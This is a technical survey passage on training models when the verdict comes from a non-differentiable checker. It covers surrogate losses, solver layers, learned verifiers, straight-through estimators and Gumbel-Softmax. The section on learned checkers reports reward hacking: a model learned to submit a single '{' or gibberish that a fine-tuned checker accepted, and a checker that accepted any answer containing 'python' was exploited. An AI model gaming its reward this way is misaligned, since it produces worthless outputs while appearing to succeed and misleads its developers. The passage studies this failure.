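When the checker accepts an answer, the developer can treat it as the correct one and minimise its cross-entropy. When the checker rejects an answer to which the model gave probability p, the natural counterpart is to minimise −ln(1 − p). If the model gives each possible answer its own score and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, the gradient step lowers the rejected answer's score and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The most probable of these gets the largest increase, even if it is also wrong.

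Having one correct answer doesn't fully solve the problem either. Thousands of different programs might pass the same tests, but cross-entropy on a single reference program penalises the model for giving probability to any of the others. (A reference answer can still help methods that perturb the weights and compare scores, since cross-entropy separates networks whose accuracy is tied.)

### A steep sigmoid in place of the step

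If the correct answer is known and the aim is to count errors faithfully, a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, can replace the hard step. Nguyen and Sanner use

1/(1 + e^(Km)),

which approaches the zero-one loss as the constant K grows. The slopes in the table are magnitudes.

| K | Loss at m = −0.2 | Slope at m = −0.2 | Slope at m = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 0.00000002 |
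| 100 | 1.00 | 0.0000002 | about 10^(−85) |

At K = 100 the curve is almost exactly the zero-one loss, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the last slope to zero, which brings back the plateau.

With K = 1, the loss is 1 − p, which is the failure rate of a classifier that samples its answer. The gradient of −ln p is the gradient of −p divided by p, so cross-entropy has a much larger gradient on confident mistakes. At m = −2, its slope is 0.88, compared with 0.10 for the sigmoid loss. The larger gradient keeps training from stalling, but it also gives outliers more influence. Under the sigmoid loss, an outlier's loss never exceeds 1.

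The sigmoid loss is also calibrated, as Bartlett and colleagues show, but it isn't convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor local minimum. In the example with inputs at ±0.01 and ±1, the sigmoid loss is lowest for large positive w, which is correct. But gradient descent from w = 0 starts in the negative direction, because near zero the inputs at ±1 still contribute most to the gradient, and it then stops at a local minimum.

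Nguyen and Sanner therefore start from a hinge-loss solution and run gradient descent with K = 2, then with K = 20 and K = 200. Between descents they shift one weight at a time to look for a lower loss further away. This method made fewer training errors than the three standard classifiers they tried on six of seven real data sets, and on the seventh it tied with two of them at zero errors. It did about as well as the standard methods on held-out data, and better on five of the seven data sets after they added 10% noise. It also ran about a hundred times faster than their combinatorial searches for the fewest errors.

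### Using the checker's code or a solver

A developer who can read the checker's code can try to replace each hard condition with a smooth approximation. The test "a is at least 3 and b is at most 2" becomes the product of two sigmoids, one in a − 3 and one in 2 − b. Making each sigmoid steeper matches the original comparison more closely but shrinks the gradient far from the threshold. Long tests are harder because the product can become tiny: twenty sigmoids that each equal 0.5 give about one in a million. Taking logarithms helps by turning the product into a sum, but string operations and table lookups still have no obvious smooth version.

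Researchers have built such relaxations for logical formulas and for some solvers, programs that search for values meeting a set of constraints. Fredrikson, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Modulo Theories*, describe both, along with two approaches that leave the solver as it is. Vlastelica and colleagues introduced one of these in 2019, for a network that feeds costs to a solver such as a shortest-path program. The solver's choice is piecewise constant in the costs. Their backward pass shifts the costs in the direction that the loss suggests, calls the solver again, and uses the difference between the two solutions as the gradient:

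gradient = (y′ − y)/λ,

where y is the original solution, y′ is the solution for the shifted costs, and λ sets the size of the shift.

Suppose a network assigns cost 4 to route A and cost 5 to route B, and the correct route is B. The solver picks A, so y = (1, 0). A loss that counts wrong entries has slope (1, −1) with respect to y. With λ = 2, the shifted costs are 6 and 3, the solver picks B, and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). A descent step therefore raises the cost of A and lowers the cost of B. With λ = 0.3, the shifted costs are 4.3 and 4.7, the solver picks A again, and the gradient is zero. The method needs a second solver call for each example. Fredrikson and colleagues note that it works only if the solver's objective is linear in its inputs.

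SMTLayer gets corrections from a logic solver. The network outputs scores, the layer converts their signs to true or false, and the solver derives the final answer from these values and a fixed formula. If the answer is wrong, the backward pass gives the solver the corrected answer, and the solver identifies which of the network's values conflict with it. Suppose the formula is "y is true when z₁ and z₂ are both true", and the network's scores are 2 for z₁ and −0.3 for z₂. The solver returns false. If the correct answer is true, z₂ conflicts with it, so the layer sends back the cross-entropy gradient for making z₂ true. When several corrections would work, one version of the method keeps the values in which the network is most confident and changes the others.

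Fredrikson and colleagues report that networks with this layer needed fewer training examples than conventional networks but required more computation. The true gradient through the solver is still zero, so the layer uses a different rule in the backward pass, much as the straight-through estimator does for hard steps inside a network. The method also needs the correct final answer and a formula that connects it to the network's outputs, and a remote checker that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" provides neither.

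### A network that predicts the verdict

A second network can learn to imitate the checker from its verdicts alone. Each output submitted to the checker becomes a training example labeled with its verdict, so the network can be trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The trained network is differentiable, so backpropagation can run through it into the model that produced the output.

*Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) applies a similar idea to synthetic speech. A recognition network estimates the probability of the original text given the speech model's output tokens, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. The tokens are discrete, so the method uses the Gumbel-Softmax approximation to pass the gradient through the choice of token. The speech model can then train on the reward's gradient directly, without a policy-gradient algorithm.

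The predictor's gradient points towards a higher predicted verdict, but the real verdict may not improve. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that high average accuracy is not enough because optimisation leads to the outputs that the learned reward overrates. A predictor might be right on 99.9% of ordinary answers and still give the highest score to a kind of nonsense that never appeared in its training data. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes the same problem in design tasks, where gradient search on a learned predictor moves away from the data and the predictor's errors accumulate.

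Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the effect in mathematics. They fine-tuned a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the small model's precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of right answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used the two checkers together as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter model. To detect whether this model was exploiting the checkers, they had GPT-4o mark its answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint.

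After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply but GPT-4o's marks did not, and they later fell steeply. The model had learned to submit a single character such as "{", or long runs of gibberish, which the fine-tuned checker accepted. The original checker, before fine-tuning, was less accurate, but training with it showed no such exploitation and produced a better final model, which averaged 57.3 across the test sets against 55.6. Training with another trained checker, which outputs a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, also showed no such exploitation. Huang and colleagues used policy gradients, so training exposed these weaknesses through sampled answers and their scores alone, with no gradient passing through the checker.

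*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak and a strong model as graders of medical and scientific answers. The weak grader agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time and the strong one 92%. When the weak grader supplied the training reward, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. In one study, randomly flipping the verdicts on 40% of questions reduced a model's final score only from about 76% to 72%. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of learned checkers, but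 its results on programming tasks also depend on the checker's quality. A 4-billion-parameter checker caught slightly more of the correct programs than a larger one, but it accepted more wrong ones, and training with it worked less well.

A predictor's gradient can also be unhelpful even before an optimizer exploits the predictor. *Learning While Searching* (2026) tests this on two design problems whose simulators are differentiable, so the true gradient is available for comparison. Without an offline retraining phase, following the predictor's gradient would have reduced the true error at 47% of the points tested, no better than chance. With retraining, it would have done so at 92% of points on one problem and 79% on the other.

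Those predictors learned a continuous error, which carries more information than a correct-or-incorrect verdict, so a predictor trained on verdicts may need even more updating. Its accuracy also changes as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a learned checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The real checker therefore has to evaluate new outputs throughout training to keep the predictor reliable, which reduces the number of checker calls the predictor saves.

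## The straight-through estimator

All these substitutes replace the loss or the checker. When the hard step is inside the network and everything after it is differentiable, a smaller change is enough. The straight-through estimator keeps the hard step in the forward pass and changes only the slope that the backward pass uses for that step.

### The rule for a threshold and for a sample

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the rule in his 2012 online lectures on neural networks. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, gave it its name. Suppose a unit with score u outputs h = 1 if u > 0 and h = 0 otherwise. The chain rule gives dL/du = dL/dh × dh/du, and the second factor is zero. The straight-through estimator replaces that factor with 1, the slope of the identity function:

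dL/du ≈ dL/dh.

The straight-through estimator passes the gradient at the step's output unchanged to the step's input, and backpropagation continues from there. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's 1950s learning rule for single-layer networks.

In the three-input classifier example, let u = w·x − 1 and let the loss on each input be ½(1 − h)², since the right answer is always "yes". At w = 0.8 the outputs are 0, 0 and 1, so dL/dh is −1, −1 and 0. The estimated slope for w is −(0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = −0.5, so gradient descent raises w. The true slope of the average shortfall at w = 0.8 is also −0.5, because both calculations add up −x over the inputs the classifier gets wrong and divide by three.

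In code, the rule needs a stop-gradient function, which returns its input unchanged but has slope zero in the backward pass:

```
hard = 1 if u > 0 else 0
h = hard + u - stop_gradient(u)
```

The last two terms cancel in the forward pass, so h is exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass only the middle term has a slope. For drawing one item from a list, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, give an equivalent version:

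```
p = softmax(scores)
d = one_hot(random item drawn with probabilities p)
out = d + p - stop_gradient(p)
```

Here d has a 1 in the position of the drawn item and 0 elsewhere. The backward pass treats this vector as if it were p, which varies smoothly with the scores. (The straight-through Gumbel-Softmax estimator uses a different smooth function in place of p.)

Bengio and colleagues tested the straight-through estimator on handwritten digits. Their network had 2,000 hidden units, each with a gate that was open about 10% of the time, so that a computer could skip most of the computation. The test error was 1.39% with the straight-through estimator and 1.89% with an unbiased score-function estimator, which also needed a learning rate for the gates 100 times smaller than for the rest of the network. The best network without random gates reached 1.60%. These are small differences on an easy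 data set, but they showed that the straight-through estimator could compete with an unbiased one despite its bias.

### ReLU-shaped, clipped and bump-shaped slopes

Researchers have since tried other slopes in place of the constant 1. The ReLU rule uses 1 for positive u and 0 otherwise. The clipped ReLU rule uses 1 only when u is between 0 and an upper limit. For units that output −1 or 1, a common choice is a slope of 1 when u is between −1 and 1, and 0 outside that range.

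Yin and colleagues compared three of these rules on networks whose hidden units round their outputs to 4 levels (2 bits) or 16 levels (4 bits). They trained LeNet-5 to classify handwritten digits and two deeper networks to classify small photographs.

| Network | Bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| VGG-11 | 2 | 86.6% | 88.7% | 90.9% |
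| ResNet-20 | 2 | 46.5% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 4 | 54.2% | 86.6% | 91.2% |

The choice of rule hardly matters in the shallow network, but the deepest one trains only with some of the rules. The rounded units are flat below zero and above their top level, and the clipped rule has slope zero in the same places. The identity rule did poorly even from a good starting point. When Yin and colleagues took good weights found with the other two rules and continued with the identity rule at a learning rate of 0.00001, the loss rose within 20 epochs (passes through the data). When they returned to the normal learning rates, training ended at much worse weights.

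Clipping can also bring back the problem of zero gradients. If a unit's score is outside the window for every input, its incoming weights get zero gradient, and the unit stops learning unless changes in earlier layers move its score back into the window.

Spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of biological neurons, rely on the same kind of replacement. Each unit adds its inputs over time to a stored value v, part of which leaks away at every time step. When v crosses a threshold, the unit emits a spike and resets. The spike is a step function of v, so training uses a surrogate derivative, usually a bump centred on the threshold. One common bump is 1/(1 + k|v − 1|)² for a threshold of 1. With k = 10, the slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.25 at v = 0.9 and 0.03 at v = 0.5, so a unit that nearly fired gets a much larger update than one far from firing. The backward pass runs through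 every time step and multiplies many of these slopes, so a very narrow bump can make the gradient vanish, while a very wide one approximates the real step poorly.

### A loss that the rule makes worse

Suppose a bit b is 1 with probability p, and the loss is (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.3025 when b = 1 and 0.2025 when b = 0, so its average is 0.2025 + 0.1p. The true derivative with respect to p is 0.1 everywhere, so training should push p down to 0.

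The straight-through estimator uses the slope of the loss at the drawn value, 2(b − 0.45). This is 1.1 when b = 1 and −0.9 when b = 0, which averages to

1.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = 2(p − 0.45).

At p = 0.2 the average gradient estimate is −0.5, so gradient descent raises p. It settles at p = 0.45, where the average loss is 0.2475, higher than the 0.2225 at the start. Drawing more samples would make gradient descent move in this wrong direction more reliably.

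In effect, the rule minimises (p − 0.45)², the loss at the bit's average value, instead of the bit's average loss. The two differ because the rule depends on how the formula (b − 0.45)² behaves between 0 and 1, although b is always 0 or 1. The formula 0.2025 + 0.1b matches it at both of those values, but would make the straight-through estimate exactly 0.1, the true gradient. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the true gradient depends only on the loss at the hard outputs, whereas estimators of this kind also depend on how the formula continues between them.

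Bengio and colleagues wrote that the estimate has the right sign for a single layer of units. That holds if the loss only rises or only falls between the two outputs. Here the loss falls until 0.45 and then rises, so the estimate can have the wrong sign even with one unit.

### ReinMax: using the slope at both ends

Liu and colleagues proved that the straight-through estimator is, on average, a first-order approximation of the true gradient. For a draw from a list, that gradient is

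Σᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ) ∇pᵢ,

where fᵢ is the loss for item i. Computing it exactly would mean running the rest of the network once for every item. The straight-through estimator replaces each difference fᵢ − fⱼ with the slope at j times the distance from j to i, which is the first term of a Taylor series. The result is exact if the loss is linear in the output. For the bit, the true difference between b = 1 and b = 0 is 0.1, but extending the slope at 0 gives −0.9 and extending the slope at 1 gives 1.1.

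Their method, ReinMax, replaces the difference with the average of the slopes at the two ends, times the distance between them. For the bit, this is (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1, the correct value at every p. The method is exact for any quadratic loss. With the cubic loss |b − 0.45|³, it gives 0.15, which has the right sign but is about twice the true difference of 0.075.

A single draw shows the slope at only one end, so ReinMax changes the weights on the draws. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score that training adjusts. The straight-through estimator multiplies the observed slope by p(1 − p). ReinMax multiplies it by (1 − p)/2 after a 1 and by p/2 after a 0, so the rarer outcome gets the larger weight. At p = 0.2, where the true derivative in s is 0.016, single draws give:

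| Estimator | Estimate if b = 1 | Estimate if b = 0 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 0.176 | −0.144 | −0.080 | 0.128 |
| ReinMax | 0.440 | −0.090 | 0.016 | 0.212 |
| Score-function, average loss as baseline | 0.064 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

ReinMax removes the bias but increases the scatter. On a problem this small, the score-function estimator is better than both.

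Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 128 such bits, with exponents of 1.5, 2 and 3. ReinMax came close to the best possible loss for all three, while the straight-through estimator performed poorly. They also trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a code, here made of discrete choices, and reconstruct the image from it. Over six code sizes, the average training loss was 103.2 with ReinMax, 105.2 with straight-through Gumbel-Softmax and 116.7 with the plain straight-through estimator. ReinMax took no more time or memory than the plain estimator in this test. On ListOps, which requires a network to work out the structure of nested list operations, the gap was smaller, with 68.1% accuracy against 66.3%.

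ReinMax also beat a strong score-function method, RODEO, on three image sets. On handwritten characters from many alphabets, ReinMax's training loss was 107.8, and RODEO's was 115.9 when it evaluated the loss twice per step. Liu and colleagues found that RODEO did better on simpler problems with fewer variables or larger batches. Their explanation is that a score-function estimator uses only one number from each draw, the loss, while ReinMax uses a whole vector of slopes, which helps most when many choices affect the loss at once.

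### Successors in 2026

*Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) measured the standard deviation of the gradient estimates in a small autoencoder and found 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. The paper introduces two variants, ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV, which reduce this variation by averaging over extra random draws. One of them had the lowest training loss in five of six settings, but that loss was always less than 1% below ReinMax's, and the extra draws make each update about three times slower. ReinMax-Rao did best with 16 or 64 options per choice, which suggests that low variance matters more as the number of options grows.

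ReDGE, a method from Gourevitch and colleagues, turns Gaussian noise into a nearly discrete sample through a few smooth denoising steps and backpropagates through them. With a single step, it is identical to the straight-through estimator. They used it to steer a model that fills in Sudoku grids. Without guidance, an early version of the model solved about 1% of 1,000 puzzles. ReDGE raised this to 89%, while the strongest older estimators reached the mid-80s and the plain straight-through rule did much worse. When they optimised the cell probabilities directly, without the model, the best estimators solved more than 90% of the puzzles and ReDGE did worse.

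On a third task, steering an image generator towards a text description, the plain rule did about as well as ReDGE, and ReinMax did much worse than both. Lower theoretical bias is therefore not enough reason to choose an estimator. ReDGE also has a setting for how closely its final step approximates a hard sample. Gourevitch and colleagues proved that the gradient goes to zero as the approximation becomes exact, so a very close approximation brings the plateau back.

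### When the false gradient still descends

The one-bit example shows that no guarantee can cover every loss, so theorists have concentrated on particular networks. Yin and colleagues analysed a network with a trainable layer of hard steps followed by a trainable weighted sum, using a squared loss and Gaussian inputs. They compared the straight-through estimate with the gradient of the population loss, which is the average loss over all possible inputs. The population loss has a slope even though the loss on each example is flat, because averaging over a continuous range of inputs smooths the steps, much as adding noise would.

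With the ReLU or clipped ReLU rule, they proved that the average estimate never points against the true gradient. With a small enough learning rate, the population loss falls at every step until training reaches a minimum or a saddle point, provided the first-layer weights don't shrink towards zero. The identity rule also has a non-negative correlation with the true gradient in this network. But its estimate does not go to zero at certain local minima, so training approaches them and then moves away. Leaving those minima might help, since they are not the best ones, but in the ResNet-20 experiment the identity rule also moved training away from good weights.

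In *Beyond Discreteness*, Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025) studied the realistic case of a limited number of examples, using a similar network in which the first-layer weights are also binary and the labels come from a hidden network of the same form. With n inputs per unit, they proved that on the order of n² examples are enough for the average of the weights over training to converge to the optimum. Their proof needs about n⁴ examples for the weights themselves to reach it. When the labels contain noise, the weights repeatedly reach the optimum exactly and then leave it. In their experiments, the method failed on non-Gaussian data, but normalising the data made it work again.

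*Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) proves that the identity rule converges when the output weights are fixed, all other weights start at zero, and the loss is a hinge loss. If the network is wide enough, the weights of every hidden unit stay proportional to one shared vector v. Each update is then a subgradient step on the convex loss max(0, −y v·x), where x is the input and y is its label, +1 or −1. This is the perceptron rule. Suppose every input has length at most R and some linear classifier separates the two classes by a margin γ. After one pass through n examples, the weights from a randomly chosen step have an expected error rate of at most R²/(γ²n). With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 1%. The result doesn't contradict Yin and colleagues, who trained both layers. But the network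 in the proof never becomes more than a linear classifier, so the result is little evidence about deep networks.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2019) justify the rule more generally in *Straight-Through Estimator as Projected Wasserstein Gradient Flow*. They describe it as moving each sample slightly down the slope of the loss, then choosing the discrete distribution whose average is closest to that of the moved samples. They argue that this reduces the expected loss. The one-bit example is a counterexample, because the average of the moved samples is closer to 0.45 and p increases with it.

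Even where the straight-through rule reduces the loss, it may stop at poor weights. Ergen and colleagues showed that training a wide enough network with hard-step activations can be rewritten as a convex problem, which a standard solver can solve exactly. In their comparisons, the solver reached a lower training loss than straight-through training did from any of five random starts. For two-layer networks narrower than the number of examples, the computation their method needs grows as the number of examples to the power 3r, where r is the rank of the data (the number of independent directions in it). The method is therefore limited to small problems or very wide networks.

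### Training with rounded weights

The straight-through estimator is mainly used today for quantisation-aware training, which prepares a network to run with low-precision numbers. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) describes the estimator as the most widely used rule for this purpose. The backward pass treats rounding as the identity within the allowed range, so the stored full-precision weight receives the gradient of its rounded copy. Values clipped to that range receive zero gradient.

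For example, suppose a weight is rounded to the nearest tenth, the loss is (q − 0.57)² for the rounded copy q, and the learning rate is 0.1. A stored weight of 0.53 gives q = 0.5, where the slope is −0.14. Two updates with this slope raise the stored weight to 0.544 and then to 0.558, which rounds to 0.6. If only the rounded weight were kept, each update would add 0.014 to 0.5, and rounding would return it to 0.5.

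At q = 0.6 the slope is +0.06, so the stored weight falls, and two steps later q is back at 0.5. q keeps switching between the two values, although 0.6 is better. A smaller learning rate doesn't prevent this, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps in the same proportion. The stored weight stays closer to 0.55, but q is still 0.5 about three steps in ten. If training stops on one of those steps, the network keeps the worse value.

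*StableQAT* (2026) attributes a "substantial gradient mismatch" to the difference between rounding and the identity function. *CAGE* (2025) adds a correction based on the curvature of the loss, and reports better results than existing methods in training language models of up to 800 million parameters. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) describes the theoretical understanding of such training as limited, and the proofs above cover two-layer networks and rely on strong assumptions about the data.

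### Why the rule cannot cross the checker

The formula dL/du ≈ dL/dh replaces the slope of the hard step with 1 but still needs dL/dh, the slope of everything after the step. For a hidden unit or a rounded weight, the later layers and a smooth loss supply that slope. If h is the network's final answer and L comes from a checker's verdict, dL/dh is itself zero or undefined, so the estimate is too. ReinMax averages the slopes at both ends, which are both zero in this case. ReDGE has the same limitation because it also multiplies by the derivative of the loss.

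The Sudoku experiments worked because their loss measured more than whether the grid was correct. It counted how often each digit appeared in each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks, and summed the squared differences between those counts and one. This formula has a gradient with respect to every cell. If the loss had been 0 for a solved grid and 1 for any other, all the estimators in that comparison would have returned a gradient of zero.

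For the same reason, the straight-through estimator can pass a gradient back through a language model's sampled tokens, but not through the compiler and tests that check the program the model wrote. A developer would have to get that gradient from a learned predictor of whether the program passes, or use the score-function estimator, which doesn't need that gradient.

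## The Gumbel-Softmax relaxation

Unlike the straight-through estimator, which changes only the backward pass, a relaxation changes the forward pass. It replaces the hard choice with a smooth blend of the options, so the backward pass uses the true slope of what the network computed. The standard relaxation for drawing one item from a list is the Gumbel-Softmax. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, discovered it independently. The second paper calls it "Concrete".

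### The Gumbel-max trick

The relaxation starts from an exact method for drawing an item. Each item k has a positive weight α_k, and its probability is α_k divided by the total weight. For each item, the method draws a random number u_k uniformly between 0 and 1 and converts it to Gumbel noise, g_k = −log(−log u_k). It then picks the item with the largest log α_k + g_k.

This picks every item with exactly the right probability, for the following reasons:

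1. The quantity E_k = −log u_k has an exponential distribution, like the waiting time for an event that happens once per minute on average.
2. The noisy score log α_k + g_k equals −log(E_k/α_k), so the largest noisy score belongs to the item with the smallest E_k/α_k.
3. E_k/α_k is the waiting time for an event that happens α_k times per minute.
4. The probability that event k comes first is the integral over t of α_k e^(−α_k t), the density of event k at time t, times e^(−α_i t) for every other item i, the chance that event i has not happened yet. The integral equals α_k/Σα_i.

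Three items with weights 2, 0.5 and 1 have probabilities 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29. If the noise happens to be 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, the noisy scores are 0.79, −0.19 and 1.00. The trick picks the third item, although the first has twice its weight.

All the randomness is now in the noise, which doesn't depend on the weights. For a Gaussian variable, the same rewriting (mean plus σ times standard noise) is enough to make backpropagation work, and is called the reparameterization trick. Here the last operation picks the item with the highest score, and that pick is piecewise constant. The third item stays the winner until the first item's score rises by 0.21, so the slope of the pick is zero. Averaging over more draws doesn't help because, as Gourevitch and colleagues point out, the slope is zero for almost every value of the noise, so its average is zero too, even though the average loss does change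 with the weights.

### A softmax in place of the maximum

The relaxation replaces the maximum with a softmax at temperature τ:

y_k = exp((log α_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_i exp((log α_i + g_i)/τ).

The result is a list of positive shares that add up to 1. The share of item k has slope y_k(1 − y_k)/τ with respect to its own score. For the draw above:

| τ | Relaxed sample | Slope of the third share |
|---|---|---|
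| 10 | (0.34, 0.31, 0.35) | 0.02 |
| 1 | (0.38, 0.14, 0.47) | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | (0.11, 0.00, 0.89) | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) | 0.0000001 |

The softmax preserves the order of the noisy scores, so the item that the Gumbel-max trick would have picked always gets the largest share. Rounding a relaxed sample therefore gives an exact sample at any temperature. Jang and colleagues trained their networks on relaxed samples and tested them on rounded ones.

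### The temperature trade-off

At τ = 0.01 this draw contributes almost nothing to the gradient. But if two items nearly tie, the slope can reach 1/(4τ) = 25. At low temperatures the gradient estimate therefore depends on rare draws with very large slopes, and its variance grows without limit as τ approaches zero. At high temperatures every draw contributes a moderate slope, but the rest of the network receives blends that are far from a hard choice, so training minimises a different loss.

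The one-bit example from the section on the straight-through estimator shows both effects. The loss is (b − 0.45)², b is 1 with probability p = 0.2, and the true derivative of the expected loss with respect to the score is 0.016. With two items, the relaxed bit is a sigmoid of the noisy score divided by τ.

| τ | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.023 | 0.058 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.23 |
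| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.75 |

At τ = 1 the average has the wrong sign, so gradient descent would raise p when it should lower it. The sign is correct below about τ = 0.17. At τ = 0.01 the bias is nearly gone, but the relaxation needs about 2,200 draws to bring the typical error down to the size of the slope. The score-function estimator with the average loss as its baseline needs two or three draws. As with ReinMax, the relaxation can only have an advantage on problems with many choices, where it gets a separate slope for each choice.

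In *REBAR*, Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017) ran full training on this loss. Training with each of the unbiased estimators reached the best solution, in which the bit is always 0, while training with the Gumbel-Softmax estimator converged to a solution in which the bit stayed random. On a problem this simple, lowering the temperature was enough to get an acceptable solution.

The usual compromise is annealing, starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training. Jang and colleagues set the temperature to τ = max(0.5, e^(−rt)), where t is the training step and r is 0.0001 or 0.00001. With the larger r, the temperature falls from 1 to its floor of 0.5 in about 7,000 steps. They trained an autoencoder whose code had 20 choices with 10 options each, and reached a test loss of 101.5. The best score-function method they tried reached 107.0 and the plain straight-through estimator 110.9.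 On a second task, predicting the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, a fixed τ of 1 worked well and annealing was unnecessary. Maddison and colleagues had more mixed results, sometimes beating and sometimes losing to VIMCO, a strong score-function method.

### Hard samples with relaxed slopes

Some networks can't use a blend. For example, a parser that decides which two neighbouring words to join next has to join one pair, and blending all the possible trees would lose the computation saved by choosing. For such cases, Jang and colleagues proposed the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. In the three-item example, the forward pass sends on (0, 0, 1), and the backward pass uses the slopes of the blend, (0.38, 0.14, 0.47). In their autoencoder, this raised the test loss from 101.5 to 107.8. Liu and colleagues found that the method works best at temperatures of 1 or below, whereas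 the plain straight-through estimator works best at 1 or above.

This variant also adds unnecessary scatter to the slopes, because many different noise values lead to the same pick and the same loss but give different slopes. Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020) remove much of this scatter in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*. They keep the pick, redraw the noise K times from the values that would have produced it, and average the slopes. The redraws use an exact formula, and the network still computes its loss only once. The Rao-Blackwell theorem guarantees that this averaging leaves the mean unchanged and never increases the variance.

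For the one-bit example, the effect of averaging over all the noise is:

| τ | Average estimate | Standard deviation, one noise draw | Standard deviation, all noise averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.050 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.64 | 0.21 |

The variance falls by 24% at τ = 1, by 85% at 0.1 and by 98% at 0.01, so low temperatures become usable. (As τ approaches zero, the averaged estimates for this bit become exactly ReinMax's.)

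Paulus and colleagues saw the same pattern in real training. On the shortest ListOps expressions, ten redraws raised accuracy from 38.8% to 66.4% at τ = 0.01, but only from 65.8% to 66.7% at τ = 1. In their autoencoders, redrawing lowered the variance throughout training, and the best models used an average temperature of 0.35 instead of 0.65. Redrawing helps less with larger batches, which already average out some of the same noise. With 16 options per choice, it reduced the test loss from 98.8 to 96.8 at a batch size of 20, but only from 92.6 to 92.2 at 200.

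They expect the redraws to add almost no computing time, since the network that follows usually does most of the computation. The slowdown that Wang and Bui report for such redraws is probably due to their small autoencoders, in which the network that follows needs little computation.

### Denoising in place of Gumbel noise

ReDGE, the 2026 denoising method from Gourevitch and colleagues, borrows from diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in steps. An image model has to learn how to remove the noise. For a list of items with known scores, Gourevitch and colleagues show that the best guess of the clean choice has an exact formula:

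guess = softmax(scores + αx/σ²),

where x is the current noisy vector, α is the strength of the signal in it and σ is the strength of the noise. Each step computes this guess and moves x part of the way towards it. In their schedule, σ = t and α = 1 − t, with t falling from 1 to 0. The factor α/σ² is 0 at t = 1, so the first guess is just the list of probabilities, whatever the noise. The factor is 2 at t = 0.5 and 90 at t = 0.1, by which point the softmax is close to a hard maximum.

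The last value of t before zero therefore acts as the temperature. Gourevitch and colleagues recommend three to five steps and a last value between 0.5 and 0.9. In their image-generation task, ReDGE did better than the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax and was less sensitive to its settings. In the Sudoku test where ReDGE did worse than the best estimators, the Gumbel-Softmax did too.

### What the next stage must accept

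The gradient of a relaxed sample is useful only if whatever receives the sample accepts fractional mixtures and produces output that changes smoothly as the shares change. A neural network usually meets both conditions. It turns an item into a vector by looking up a row in a table, and for a mixture it can take the average of the rows, weighted by the shares.

A compiler meets neither condition. If a model relaxes its choice of operator in a program, the compiler receives 38% of a plus sign, 14% of a minus sign and 47% of a multiplication sign, which isn't a program. Similarly, a proof checker can't accept a fractional proof step, and an exact-match test can't accept a fractional digit. A developer could round the mixture before submitting it, but then the verdict stays constant until another option has the largest share, so the gradient is zero again. The straight-through variant passes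 on a single choice, which a compiler can accept, but like the plain rule it still needs the verdict to have a slope.

A relaxation can still pass a gradient through a language model's tokens if the final loss is differentiable, as in the speech system that trained on a recognition network's output.

### Mixtures of tokens inside a language model

Researchers have tested a method called soft thinking, in which a language model reasons by feeding itself the average of all token vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, instead of drawing one token at each step. They hoped that this mixture could carry several lines of reasoning at once.

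In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on three 32-billion-parameter models and eight sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. None of the models had extra training for it.

| Model | Average score, sampled tokens | Average score, mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 72.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 80.1 |
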